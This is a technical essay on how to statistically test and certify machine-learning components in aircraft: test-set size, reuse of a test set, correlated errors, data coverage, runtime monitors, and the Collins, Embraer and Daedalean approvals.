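The failure probability is about 0.7%, and almost all of it comes from the rare condition, low sun. A random test of 1,000 images would contain only about 20 with low sun. With this method, engineers can test as many low-sun images as they like and use the weight to correct for the oversampling. If the share of low-sun images rises to 10%, they can recalculate the failure probability as 3.1% without testing again.

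Both factors are hard to estimate for real cells, which are much smaller than these groups. There are so many possible camera images that nearly every cell contains no example. Engineers have to describe each image by a few numbers and test only a sample of cells, and both steps add uncertainty to the total. A disturbed copy of a known image may also be easier for the model than a new scene. The method is therefore better suited to inputs made up of a few measured quantities. Dong and colleagues' case studies used simulated underwater vehicles and real ground vehicles.

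### Reusing a test set

The confidence attached to a test result is valid only if the developers froze the model before testing it. In practice, teams often test several models, keep the best, study its mistakes and try again. As critics point out, this invalidates the stated confidence.

Suppose a team tests 20 detectors, each with a true miss rate just over 2%, on the same 1,000 signs. Each detector has about a 0.5% chance of missing nine signs or fewer and so wrongly appearing to meet the 2% limit. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is about 9%. The detector with the fewest misses will typically miss about 12 signs, a measured rate of about 1.2%, even though it is no better than the others.

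Repairing a model and then repeating the same test is riskier. If developers retrain their detector on images similar to the 15 signs it missed, it may find all 1,000 when they rerun the test. The exact binomial formula would then give an upper limit of 0.46% on the miss rate at 99% confidence. But the developers have corrected only the mistakes this test revealed, and the detector may miss other signs as often as before. Lacasa and colleagues' procedure carries the same risk, because engineers use test errors to improve the data and the model. They would need fresh data after each round of improvement to support the final figures.

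Cima and colleagues address the problem in a footnote that corrects a misleading passage in the first CoDANN report. They confirm that models should be compared on the validation set, and add that several models can be tested on the test set, but only with careful control to avoid invalidating the guarantees.

One control is to use a new test set for each attempt. The developers then cannot tailor a model to images they have already studied, but a team that keeps submitting bad models will still pass by luck eventually. To prevent this, the team can set a maximum number of attempts and divide α by it. With 20 attempts and an overall confidence of 99%, each test needs 99.95% confidence. A failure-free test then requires 7.6/p examples instead of 4.6/p, about 65% more. In a test of 1,000 signs with a 2% limit, the detector may miss at most six signs instead of nine.

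The same division of α is enough even if the team reuses one test set, provided that the developers learn only that a model has failed and stop at the first one that passes. When they build each new model, they then know nothing about the test set except that all the earlier models failed. They could therefore in principle have specified all 20 models in advance, so the union bound applies with M = 20. If they see the exact score each time, they can adapt the next model to it, and the number of possible models grows to about 1,001¹⁹. For 1,000 signs, the union bound then gives a tolerance of 0.26, which is too large to be useful for a 2% limit.

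This strengthens the case for Durand and colleagues' proposal that a separate team should hold the test set. That team could count the attempts and report only whether a model passed. Developers still need to understand failures, so they should have another set of images. They could inspect and reuse these freely because no claim depends on them. For a rare event such as a lightning strike, there may not be enough images for both sets.

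Changes outside the network also count as attempts. After seeing the test results, a team might decide that six detections out of twelve confirm a sign, or exclude low sun from the operational design domain. Either change may be sensible, but it adapts the ML component to the test set, so the changed component needs a new test.

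## Why an error rate measured in testing may not hold in flight

The formulas for the size of a test set assume that the examples are independent and correctly labeled, and that they are drawn from the conditions the aircraft will meet, in the same proportions. They also assume that these conditions will not change after approval. If any of these assumptions is false, the formulas still give a limit on the error rate, but the limit may be wrong.

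### Twelve views of one sign

In the braking example, the ML component's error rate can depend heavily on whether the network's misses are independent. The component checks twelve images of each sign. If the network misses a sign in 10% of images and the misses are independent, the component fails to confirm 5 × 10⁻⁵ of signs, which is below the target of 2 × 10⁻⁴. But a sign that is faded or backlit in the first image will still be faded or backlit in the twelfth. If the network always got all twelve images of a sign right or all twelve wrong, the component would miss one sign in ten, 500 times the target.

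Real networks probably fall between these extremes. The beta-binomial distribution, a standard extension of the binomial, covers this case by giving each sign its own miss probability. In the table below, the average miss rate per image is always 10%, and only the correlation between images of the same sign changes (0 means independent, 1 means always the same result):

| Correlation | Chance of failing to confirm a sign | Multiple of the target |
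|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 8.1 × 10⁻³ | 41 |
| 0.5 | 7.3 × 10⁻² | 360 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 500 |

A correlation of 0.01 uses up almost the whole safety margin, and a correlation of 0.1 exceeds the target by a factor of about 40.

Pai accepts that the images are not independent, but replies that he assumes independence only to set the requirements, and that engineers must verify the finished component on realistic, correlated image sequences. One requirement is that the component as a whole miss fewer than 2 in 10,000 signs. A component shown to meet this requirement is good enough, however correlated the images are.

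This reply is valid, but it relies almost entirely on the test of the whole component. The limit of 10% per image gives little protection by itself, since a network could meet it while missing every image of one sign in ten. The image-level requirements also do not describe the worst case, because correlated mistakes are worse than random ones here. Pai calls his requirements the tolerable worst case on the grounds that random mistakes lie between perfect performance and constant failure.

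By the rule for failure-free testing, showing directly that the component misses no more than 2 × 10⁻⁴ of signs takes

ln(20) / (2 × 10⁻⁴) ≈ 15,000

independent sign encounters without a miss at 95% confidence, or about 23,000 at 99%. A component that performed exactly as the independent model predicts, missing one sign in 20,000, would pass the 15,000-encounter test less than half the time. Repeated approaches to the same few hundred signs would not count as independent encounters either. And this is for a minor failure condition. For a major one, with the rest of the example unchanged, the test would need 1.5 million encounters.

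Dependence also weakens the image-level test. Pai's formula requires 26,393 independent images. If developers took twelve images of each sign, and the correlation between images of the same sign was 0.5, their estimate would be only about as precise as one from 4,060 independent images. Using one image per sign avoids this, but signs at the same airport may also resemble each other. *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (Chigot, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) used only 1,000 real images for training, from 19 airports, because images of the same airport were so alike. Its daytime test set has 200 images from eight other airports, so for anything that varies mainly between airports, such as terrain, it is closer to a sample of eight than of 200.

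### Writing down the conditions of use

Before engineers can judge whether a test set is representative, someone has to define the operational design domain. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) explains how to do this and contributes to the unfinished SAE and EUROCAE standard. It describes a domain by its parameters, the permitted range of each and, where relevant, how often different values occur. The parameters cover the environment (such as rain or brightness), the aircraft's operation (such as altitude or pitch) and the health of the system (such as a failed sensor). Engineers start with the operating conditions of the whole aircraft, assign part of them to the ML component, and then assign all or some of that part to the model.

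One example is a component for use during take-off, at speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. The developers have too little data from runways below sea level, so they restrict the model to altitudes of zero and above, and the rest of the component has to handle the lower ones. Even this simple domain can be wrong, because heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so the component may be used in conditions that its designers left out. Some combinations of speed and altitude are within the stated ranges but never occur, such as an aircraft standing on a runway at 15,000 feet, because there are no runways that high.

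Some bad inputs fall within the permitted range, as when a scaling error turns 20,000 feet into 2,000. The list of parameters that defines the domain may also be incomplete. If it contains altitude and speed but not air temperature, a take-off in unusually warm air can produce an input that looks ordinary but that the model gets wrong. Kaakai and colleagues call this "novelty" data and warn that monitoring in flight may not detect it. If engineers had known which feature to monitor, they would have included it in the domain.

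Their main remedy is to search thoroughly for parameters during development. They add that checking the range of the model's output may catch some of the resulting errors. Neither measure can show that the list of parameters is complete, and a camera image can vary in many more ways than a pair of numbers for altitude and speed.

A network may also depend on a feature that nobody thought to list. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a system that was meant to tell bears from dogs but treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. A test set in which snow appeared with bears but not dogs would not expose the mistake. The report adds that systems in the open world will meet new kinds of objects even inside their intended domain.

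### Comparing the data with the domain

EASA expects applicants to show that their data follow the distribution specified for the domain, and its guidance suggests standard statistical tests. In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) tried this on data from simulated encounters between aircraft. They divided the range of each parameter into intervals, usually 100, and compared the share of the data in each interval with its target share.

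Data can cover nearly the whole range of a parameter but in the wrong proportions. For the difference in altitude between the two aircraft, the data fell in about 90% of the intervals, but most of it lay within 500 feet of zero, while the target distribution spread across 2,800 feet in each direction. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which is zero for a perfect match, was 1.04. Stefani and colleagues treat 0.5 or more as a failure.

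The choice of measure is unsettled. The chi-squared test, which EASA's guidance mentions, rejected even an almost perfect match, because with so much data it detects differences too small to matter. Stefani and colleagues therefore added Cramér's V, which corrects for sample size. The altitude data rated "good" on this measure, but that rating is doubtful. Their definitions imply that, for close matches, the divergence should be about half the square of V, but the published V values are at least ten times too small for this. If the V value for altitude has the same error, the altitude data fail on both measures.

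A more basic problem is choosing the target distribution. Stefani and colleagues recommend basing it on real-world data where these exist, and otherwise on reference simulations, physical assumptions or expert judgement, in that order. Their demonstration relied on expert judgement and engineering assumptions, so even a perfect match would have shown only that the data fitted the engineers' expectations. They also check one parameter at a time and assume that the training and test sets are independent.

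Combinations of parameters are harder to cover. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems*, by the same research group, divided a vertical collision-avoidance domain into 192,000 combinations. Its 1.97 million rows of simulation data covered 3.36% of them. It then removed combinations in which the aircraft were moving apart or could not come close enough in time, and the data covered 2.62% of the remaining 76,416. These low figures are unsurprising because the simulations were not designed for coverage, and the method gives engineers a list of gaps to fill. Even when a combination is covered, one example does not show that the model is reliable there.

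Filling every cell evenly also conflicts with matching the proportions found in service. For example, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) generated the runway images in *LARD 2.0* from aircraft positions drawn uniformly from the permitted approach area, whereas real approaches are presumably concentrated near the intended path. Such a set is useful for finding weak spots, but a model's average score on it does not estimate its error rate in service. Engineers can correct for this by weighting each condition by its frequency in service, as Dong and colleagues do, but they need to know those frequencies.

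Galibert and colleagues surveyed the available methods for assessing whether data are complete and representative, and tested the most relevant ones on aviation data, in a study for EASA. They identified more than fifteen factors that affect completeness and representativeness, but found no method that isolated even some of them. Expert analysis was always necessary, though they considered the methods useful for organising it.

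### Rare conditions and averages

As the low-sun example showed, an average error rate can hide poor performance in a rare condition, and a random test set contains few examples of that condition. If ten of 1,000 test signs are in dense fog and the detector finds all ten, the exact upper limit on its miss rate in fog is still 37% at 99% confidence.

Yet rare conditions may account for most of the risk. The National Academies note that learning methods favour common cases, because those cases contribute most to the average error that training is designed to reduce. In the braking example, pilots are also supposed to see the signs themselves, so the warning matters most when they don't. The relevant miss rate is therefore the one for signs the pilot has also missed. It is probably higher than the average, because fog, glare and darkness can hide a sign from the pilot and the camera at once.

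Engineers can search for conditions in which a system performs poorly. *AutoODD* (Martin, Patrikar and Scherer, 2025) tested an aircraft-detection system under 1,440 combinations of time of day, cloud, background, season and weather. A language model chose the combinations to test, helped by a statistical model that predicted where failures were likely. This method found failures faster than random sampling. But the background images came from an image generator, so unrealistic images may have caused some of the failures. The share of failed tests is also not an estimate of the error rate, because the search favoured difficult conditions. Engineers can use this kind of search to decide where to collect more data.

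### Measured drops on aviation images

Recent experiments show how far performance can fall when conditions change:

| Task | Training images | Score in daytime | Score in other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding runways | Real images, none at night | 58.6 | Night: 15.2 |
| Finding runways | The same, plus simulated day and night images | 67.5 | Night: 43.8 |
| Labelling drone images | Simulated, clear weather | 48.7 | Rain: 37.4; night: 21.3; fog: 12.9 |

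All the test images are real. The runway results are from Chigot and colleagues, who use average precision, a score that combines missed runways, false detections and badly placed outlines. The drone results are from *FlyAwareV2* (2025), which measures how well the areas labelled by the model overlap with the true ones. Both scores run from 0 to 100, but neither is a failure probability.

The largest drops occurred in conditions missing from the training images. The table shows that a good daytime score does not predict performance at night. Simulated night images nearly tripled the runway detector's night score, but it remained well below the daytime score. A careful developer would either collect images of the missing conditions or exclude those conditions from the operational design domain, so the table does not show that a model will fail in conditions it was properly tested for.

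Small departures from the domain can also affect performance. Bougacha and colleagues trained one detector only on runways that the aircraft approached from within the permitted area. It found about 57% of runways in a band just outside the limits. A second detector, also trained on examples from that band, found about 95% of them. However, it scored lower on the strict task of reporting only runways inside the limits, partly because its extra detections counted as false alarms.

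### Simulated images and wrong labels

Simulators can supply images of conditions that are dangerous or expensive to photograph, and training on these images can work well. Chigot and colleagues' detector scored 59.0 on real daytime images after training only on simulated ones, about the same as after training only on real ones. Both versions started from a network already trained on ordinary photographs, which may have helped.

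Testing on simulated images is more of a problem, because it measures the error rate in the simulator. *FlyAwareV2* gives a score of 64.5% on simulated images and 42.3% on real ones. Bougacha and colleagues compared five sources of artificial runway images. A detector trained only on images from the X-Plane flight simulator did well on other X-Plane images but poorly on images from the other four sources. Training on all five sources gave the best average result, but this doesn't show how the detector would perform with a real camera.

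As with automatic landing, developers could check the simulator against reality. They could compare a model's results on real and simulated images of the same scenes. Agreement in ordinary weather would not necessarily show that the simulator is reliable in fog, where real images are scarce and simulated ones are most useful.

Wrong labels are another source of error. Chigot and colleagues' software labelled real images automatically from the GPS positions of the aircraft and runway, so poor calibration could shift a label, and clouds could hide a runway labelled as visible. Bougacha and colleagues found that the coordinates in a public database of runway corners were often wrong by several metres, enough to make the labels unusable. A runway's position could also differ slightly between image sources. Bougacha and colleagues corrected the coordinates using another trained model, which can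 also make mistakes.

Wrong labels can make a model look worse or better than it is. A correct answer counts as a mistake if the label is wrong. But if the same labelling mistake affected the training images, the model may have learned to repeat it, and the test will count its wrong answer as correct. When a detector's answers can only be right or wrong, the true and measured error rates can differ by as much as the share of wrong labels. With 0.5% of labels wrong, a measured miss rate of 1.5% could mean a true rate anywhere from 1% to 2%. That uncertainty may be tolerable for a single image, but it is too large to show that a component misses fewer than one sign in 5,000. Showing that requires labels that are wrong much less often than once in 5,000.

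### Changes after approval

Even a test set that perfectly represents flight conditions at approval can gradually become outdated. Airports repaint markings and replace signs, airlines open new routes, and camera lenses get scratched. Rare conditions may also become more common.

Pai's answer is to describe the domain carefully and to state how long its distribution should remain stable. The failure probability then applies only to that period. This makes the claim's limits explicit, but someone still has to choose the period and notice if conditions change sooner.

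Counting errors in service is slow. Suppose a fleet of 100 aircraft passes a total of 400 signs a day. If the component misses 2 × 10⁻⁴ of them, the fleet will have about ten misses in 50,000 signs, which takes 125 days. If the miss rate doubled, there would be about twenty misses in that time, probably enough to notice. But an accurate count requires someone to record every missed sign, and a crew that sees a sign for itself may not report that the warning was absent.

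A faster approach is to look for changes in the images, which does not require knowing the right answers. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares how well three open-source tools detect such shifts and how quickly they run. An alarm from such a tool shows only that the images have changed, so engineers still have to find out whether the error rate has changed.

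### Counting unusual inputs in the error rate

EASA has separate requirements for generalisation and robustness, whereas Pai would make the limit of 0.124 per image cover both. He argues that if a model fails on a disturbed or abnormal image, its developers did not define the domain and its distribution properly. DO-178C similarly treats poor robustness in conventional software as a fault in the requirements. Counting both kinds of failure together would let engineers measure them in the same way.

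The difficulty is that the total then depends on how often abnormal inputs occur, which is usually unknown. Suppose that a smear on the lens makes the network miss half of all images, compared with 10% through a clean lens. The average stays within 0.124 as long as no more than 6% of images have a smear:

0.94 × 0.1 + 0.06 × 0.5 = 0.124

A smear affects all twelve images of a sign. With a miss probability of 0.5 per image, the component fails to confirm about 39% of signs, even if the misses are otherwise independent. The overall figure stays within 2 × 10⁻⁴ only if a smeared lens affects no more than about one sign encounter in 2,600. Engineers might get the frequency of smears from maintenance records, but they would have to guess how often a reflection or an unusual object occurs if nobody has recorded one.

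Deliberate attacks have no natural frequency. The National Academies report that stickers and similar changes to real objects can fool vision systems, and that the best models had not scored much above 70% accuracy on a standard test of resistance to such attacks. An attacker chooses an input because the model gets it wrong, so an error rate averaged over ordinary conditions does not measure the risk from attacks.

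Pai's proposal therefore works best for disturbances whose frequency engineers can measure. For other disturbances, a separate robustness requirement like EASA's is more useful, because regulators can insist on acceptable behaviour without assigning a probability to the input. But Galibert and colleagues found that most methods can verify robustness only near particular inputs.

### Doubt that the confidence level leaves out

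When Pai sets his confidence at 99.9%, the remaining 0.1% covers only bad luck in drawing the test images. It doesn't cover the possibility that the images are dependent or unrepresentative, that labels are wrong, or that conditions will change. A larger test reduces the doubt due to bad luck but not these other doubts. An engineer who thinks there is a 5% chance that the test set is seriously unrepresentative should not be much more than 95% sure of the resulting limit, whatever confidence level the formula uses.

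Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, advise the FAA that data must at least be representative, relevant, complete and accurate. They describe evidence that could support these properties but do not specify how much is enough.

An assurance argument, a structured argument like those built on the Overarching Properties, is one way to bring the doubts together. Several researchers have proposed calculating confidence in its main claim from confidence in the claims that support it. NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2017) examined twelve such proposals in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. Supporters had usually backed a method with an example in which it gave a plausible answer, rather than with an experiment or a comparison with past projects.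 Graydon and Holloway altered such examples and showed that the methods could also give implausible answers. They concluded that the methods need more validation before anyone uses them to decide whether a critical system is ready for service.

For example, suppose a system is safe only if its developers have controlled ten hazards. They are 99% confident about each of nine hazards and 10% confident about the tenth. A method that averages these figures gives about 90% confidence in the system, even though it is probably unsafe.

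Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) respond to this criticism in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*. They would first check that the argument is logically sound and that no serious objection remains unanswered, and only then use probabilities to judge the strength of the evidence. The example above would fail the first check because of the tenth hazard. Checking the argument first prevents a high probability from hiding a flaw in it, but does not show that the probabilities for a sound argument are accurate.

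Pai also cites research on pedestrian detection for cars that uses subjective logic, in which assessors state both how strongly they believe a claim and how uncertain they are. According to Pai, the research suggests this approach could help set performance targets for a model but does not explain how.

A simpler and more cautious method is to add the doubts together. Suppose engineers have a 5% doubt about each of four assumptions: independence, representativeness, correct labels and stable conditions. With another 1% for bad luck in the test, the total doubt is at most 21%, even if the doubts are related, so their confidence in the error limit should be at least 79%. To reach 99%, the five doubts would have to average no more than 0.2%. The test cannot justify so little doubt about its own assumptions. Engineers would need records of how often similar test sets later proved unrepresentative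 or wrongly labelled.

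## What approved and pending systems rely on besides the number

A test cannot justify its own assumptions, so the first cockpit systems with trained models rely heavily on other safeguards. Collins Aerospace and the FAA have agreed on how to approve a function that suggests cruising altitudes. Embraer has an approved system that warns against running off the end of the runway. Daedalean applied five years ago for approval of a camera system that spots other aircraft. All of these systems only inform the pilot, and a measured error rate does not appear to be the main argument for the safety of any of them.

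### Collins's cruise-level function

Collins's Recommended Cruise Level function tells the crew which cruising altitude would be best. A conventional algorithm can work this out but needs a lot of computing power, so Collins uses a compact neural network instead. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, say the company chose this function because it could do little harm. It is at assurance level D, and the pilot always decides whether to follow the advice.

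The FAA approved issue paper SP06883WI-Q, which records how the test results and other evidence in Collins's white paper can satisfy the rules. The issue paper applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum standards for particular types of equipment. A product that contains the network still needs its own approval.

The safety case probably depended little on the accuracy figure, because the FAA requires no probability calculation for a minor failure condition. A poor suggestion would normally waste fuel, and the crew can ignore it. Collins needed the figure mainly to show that the function works. Ford, speaking for Collins in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, said the company verifies a feature by its behaviour and effect on safety, whatever technology the feature uses.

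That approach suits this network because the conventional algorithm gives the right answer for any input. Engineers could compare the two on 300,000 randomly chosen flight situations. If they found no serious disagreement, they could claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one suggestion in 100,000 is seriously wrong, provided the situations resembled real flights. Developers of a camera system would need years to collect and label that many independent examples.

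### Embraer's runway warning

In December 2025, ANAC, Brazil's civil aviation authority, announced a special condition for neural networks and other machine learning in aircraft. Authorities issue special conditions when a design has features existing rules do not adequately cover. ANAC wrote this one while approving Embraer's Runway Overrun Awareness and Alerting System, which warns pilots during landing if the aircraft may not stop in the distance available.

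Embraer's system uses multi-layer perceptrons, a simple kind of feed-forward network, and their parameters are frozen. ANAC says Embraer chose these networks because they calculate quickly and need little memory. The system can warn the pilots but cannot operate the controls.

EASA approved the overrun warning for Embraer's E2 airliner in July 2026, after ANAC had certified it (AIN, *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer’s E2 Airliner by EASA*, 2026). This is presumably the neural-network system, although ANAC did not name the aircraft model. The timing fits, and Dubois had expected overrun warnings to be among EASA's first AI applications, followed by traffic detection (*EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*).

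ANAC's announcement contains no error rate or assurance level, so readers can't tell from it how much a measured figure counted. The system's limited role clearly mattered. If it misses a dangerous landing, the crew still has the landing calculations and visual cues that crews used before the system existed. A false warning, however, could cause harm by leading the crew to abandon a good landing close to the ground.

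### Daedalean's traffic detector

Daedalean's detector finds other aircraft in camera images and shows them to the pilot. The aeroplane version, PilotEye, began as a joint project with the avionics maker Avidyne, and the helicopter version is called Ailumina Vista. Daedalean says it applied in December 2021 for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a change to an existing aircraft design. In April 2022, the FAA responded with an issue paper and EASA with a certification review item.

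In the same month, EASA issued a special condition for small aeroplanes, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), after applicants had proposed systems with deep neural networks. It requires the applicant to meet every applicable objective in the 2021 concept paper. EASA's stated reason was that the existing specifications did not adequately cover explainability and ethics. The special condition sets no failure rate, so any number has to come from what the applicant proposes under the objectives on performance and generalisation.

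The expected approval date slipped repeatedly. Warwick, in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification*, gave early 2025. In June 2025, AIN (2025) gave the end of that year and reported that the authorities had finished two of their four audits. These audits normally cover planning, development, verification and the final product in that order, so the verification audit, which covers test results, was probably still to come. Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, later said that approval was possible early in 2026, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*. Neither authority appears to have announced approval by December 2026. Aerospace Testing International reports that the defence company Destinus has bought Daedalean, which will continue its civil work alongside military projects.

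Both versions are meant to reach level C. The severity table by Cima and colleagues implies a higher level, because it grades unnoticed wrong guidance as hazardous when another aircraft is a threat. The target is probably lower because the detector adds to existing protection. AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, describes PilotEye as a backup to existing traffic-avoidance equipment, which mostly relies on radio signals from other aircraft.

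However, the existing equipment helps least where the camera is most useful. AOPA gives the example of a glider that descends silently across the aircraft's path without either of two common devices for broadcasting its position. If the camera misses that glider, the pilot can detect it only by eye.

Flight testing alone could not have established the failure rate required for level C. The helicopter version has flown more than 1,200 test hours. Even if it never failed dangerously in that time, the 95% upper confidence bound on its dangerous failure rate would be about 2.5 × 10⁻³ per hour, 250 times the limit for a major failure condition.

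### How much protection the pilot provides

A pilot who makes the final decision can catch many of a model's mistakes, but the benefit depends on which mistakes the pilot catches. Suppose that pilots alone fail to see one threatening aircraft in 100 and that a detector misses one in 50. If the misses are independent, both fail on one aircraft in 5,000. But haze and glare affect both eyes and cameras. If the pilot also misses half of the aircraft that the detector misses, both fail on one in 100. That is every aircraft the pilot misses, so the detector adds nothing.

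Pilots may also look outside less once they trust the display. If they then miss one aircraft in ten, and their misses are still independent of the system's, the pilot and the system both miss one in 500. That is worse than one in 5,000 but better than the pilot alone. To take credit for the pilot in a safety assessment, engineers would need to measure how crews behave after months with the system.

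Pilots help more with false alarms, because they can check whether an aircraft is really there. They can't easily check an overrun warning, because they have only seconds to decide.

### A monitor and a simpler function

If the model controls something directly, the designer can put a runtime monitor beside it. ASTM International, a standards body, sets out this arrangement in its standard practice F3269 on run-time assurance. It covers any function too complex for full conventional assurance, including a trained model:

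```
sensors
  |-- trained model -------- normal output --|
  |-- simpler function ----- backup output --|-- switch -- aircraft
  |-- runtime monitor ------ which to use ---|
```

The model's output normally passes through the switch. If the monitor detects that the aircraft is approaching an unsafe state, or that the model can't be trusted, it selects the simpler backup function, which might apply the brakes if the aircraft is taxiing. Engineers can develop the monitor, the switch and the backup by ordinary fault elimination, so the model does not have to meet the strictest standard.

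The monitor must act early enough for the backup to work. A steering monitor that reacts only when a wheel leaves the runway is too late for the backup to keep the aircraft on it, however reliable the monitor is. A monitor that acts earlier leaves more room to recover but also interrupts the model more often when the model is right.

An out-of-distribution monitor checks whether the input resembles the data used in development. Cima and colleagues call this check essential for guaranteeing performance on new inputs, because a generalisation bound applies only to inputs from the intended conditions. Other monitors check for physically impossible outputs, such as a runway position that jumps 50 metres in a tenth of a second. Agogino and colleagues include several monitoring tools in their advice to the FAA, among them Copilot and R2U2, which check whether a running system satisfies written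 properties.

A direct check on the aircraft's state is the easiest to defend. If satellite navigation shows that the aircraft is drifting off the centreline, the monitor does not need to diagnose the camera model's error. But this check requires a second position measurement that is accurate enough to trust, and an aircraft that has one may not need the camera model to steer.

### When the model and the monitor fail together

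Suppose that a model gives a dangerous answer on one demand in 1,000, and that its monitor misses one error in 100. The obvious calculation is

10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵

or one undetected error in 100,000 demands. A demand is one occasion on which the system has to work, such as one approach to a sign. If there are ten an hour, the rate is 10⁻⁴ per hour.

The calculation is correct only if the second figure is the chance that the monitor misses the errors this model really makes. In symbols,

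P(undetected error) = P(model wrong) × P(monitor silent, given that the model is wrong)

Engineers may be tempted to measure the second factor by planting wrong answers in a representative set of images and counting how many the monitor misses. That measures the monitor under average conditions. The model's real errors probably cluster in difficult conditions, where the monitor may also be weak. In this invented example, 1% of demands occur in fog:

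| Conditions | Share of demands | Model wrong | Monitor misses a planted error | Undetected errors per demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 99% | 0.01% | 0.6% | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Fog | 1% | 9% | 40% | 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| All | 100% | 0.1% | 1% | 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ |

The bottom row has the same averages as before, one error in 1,000 and one miss in 100. But the system has an undetected error about once in 2,800 demands, 36 times as often as multiplying those averages would give. The same effect made this calculation wrong for separately written programs, and designing the monitor differently does not remove it if both devices use the same foggy image.

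Safety engineers often describe shared causes with a single number, β. Here it is the share of the model's errors that have a cause which also disables the monitor. With p for the model's error probability and m for the monitor's miss probability on the remaining errors, the result is

p × [β + (1 − β) × m]

For p = 10⁻³ and m = 10⁻²:

| β | Undetected errors per demand |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
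| 0.01 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.1 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.5 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |

A better monitor algorithm can't reduce the result below p × β. If one model error in ten comes from a dirty lens that also blinds the monitor, the result can't be lower than 10⁻⁴, even if the monitor catches every other error. Adding a different kind of sensor, such as radar or satellite navigation, would help more than a better algorithm.

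The backup adds its own risk. If the monitor also rejects 1% of the model's correct answers, it will switch to the backup about eleven times in 1,000 demands, and the model will have been wrong in only about one of those cases. If the backup fails once in every 1,000 times it takes over, it adds 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ to the probability of failure per demand, slightly more than undetected errors add under the simple calculation. The total is then about 2.1 × 10⁻⁵, excluding failures from shared causes.

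### What it takes to measure a monitor

To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses no more than one error in 100, testers need to see it catch about 300 independent model errors without a miss. A model that errs once in 1,000 demands produces 300 errors in about 300,000 demands. Testers would need the same number of failure-free demands to show directly that the whole system has an undetected error no more than once in 100,000 demands. The monitor makes the system safer, but it does not reduce the testing needed to prove the claim from natural errors.

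Testers can save time by producing errors artificially, for instance by adding fog to clear images. This works only if the artificial errors are as hard for the monitor to detect as natural ones, which testers could check on a small sample of natural errors.

Results from aviation tasks are limited and mixed. In the lamp trial by Luettig and colleagues, the monitoring network rejected an electric motor but not the unfamiliar green lamp. The motor is the easy case, because an input that resembles the training data but needs a different answer is more dangerous, and out-of-distribution monitors are poorly suited to finding such inputs.

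Detecting unusual inputs is also not the same as detecting wrong answers. Bougacha and colleagues' first runway detector still found more than half of the runways just outside its training area, so a monitor that rejected every image from that band would discard more correct answers than wrong ones. If 30% of a model's errors occur on images that look ordinary, a monitor that checks only for unusual images will miss at least those errors. If that model is wrong once in 1,000 images, the undetected error rate would be at least 3 × 10⁻⁴. These figures come from small trials and invented proportions, so they do not provide a general miss rate. An applicant would have to measure the miss rate for each combination of model and monitor.

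### What the authorities want recorded in service

Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that EASA asks in its guidance for data recording for three purposes: to monitor whether people use the system safely, to let the applicant keep assessing its safety, and to help investigators after an accident or incident. Soudain said that continuous assessment would support the traffic detector once it was in service. The 2025 proposal, which is not yet law, would add a duty to track performance indicators. EASA told Halldale that makers would introduce new versions of a model through a controlled and documented process.

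A useful error rate also requires records of when the model was wrong. If a traffic detector and the pilot both miss a glider, the miss is not recorded. According to an interview in Vertical, Daedalean's system already combines its camera with signals from aircraft that broadcast their positions. It could therefore count the broadcasting aircraft that the camera missed. But the count would exclude gliders without transmitters, for which the camera matters most, and these may be smaller and harder to see than the aircraft that broadcast.

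An overrun warning is easier to check because every landing ends with a known stopping point. The maker can compare that point with the predicted one, after allowing for how hard the crew braked. But landings with maximum braking on a short, wet runway are rare, so ordinary landings provide little evidence about the cases the warning is meant for.

Daedalean can later issue improved versions of its frozen model. Its chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, told Vertical that the company did not yet use data its customers collected for this but might in future.

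### Why 300,000 hours

The rule for failure-free testing gives the amount of service needed to support the limit for a major failure condition:

ln(20) / 10⁻⁵ ≈ 300,000 hours at 95% confidence

One failure raises the requirement to about 470,000 hours. Even a system with a true failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, a tenth of the limit, has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in the first 300,000 hours.

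How long this takes depends on the fleet:

| Fleet | Hours per year | Time to reach 300,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100 light aircraft, 150 hours each | 15,000 | 20 years |
| 100 airliners, 3,000 hours each | 300,000 | 1 year |
| 1,000 airliners, 3,000 hours each | 3 million | 5 weeks |

The hours count only if the system was in use, the conditions were typical and somebody would have noticed a failure. A cruise-altitude monitor that runs throughout the flight collects hours quickly. A landing warning is active for perhaps a few minutes per flight, so counting landings makes more sense than counting hours.

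Each update restarts the count of flight hours. If 100 airliners receive a new model every six months, each version flies only 150,000 hours, enough to support a failure rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. The maker could justify carrying some of the old record forward by rerunning recorded inputs through the new version and showing that it makes no mistakes that the old one avoided. However, the recordings would contain few of the rare inputs on which the versions might differ.

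### Learning while passengers are aboard

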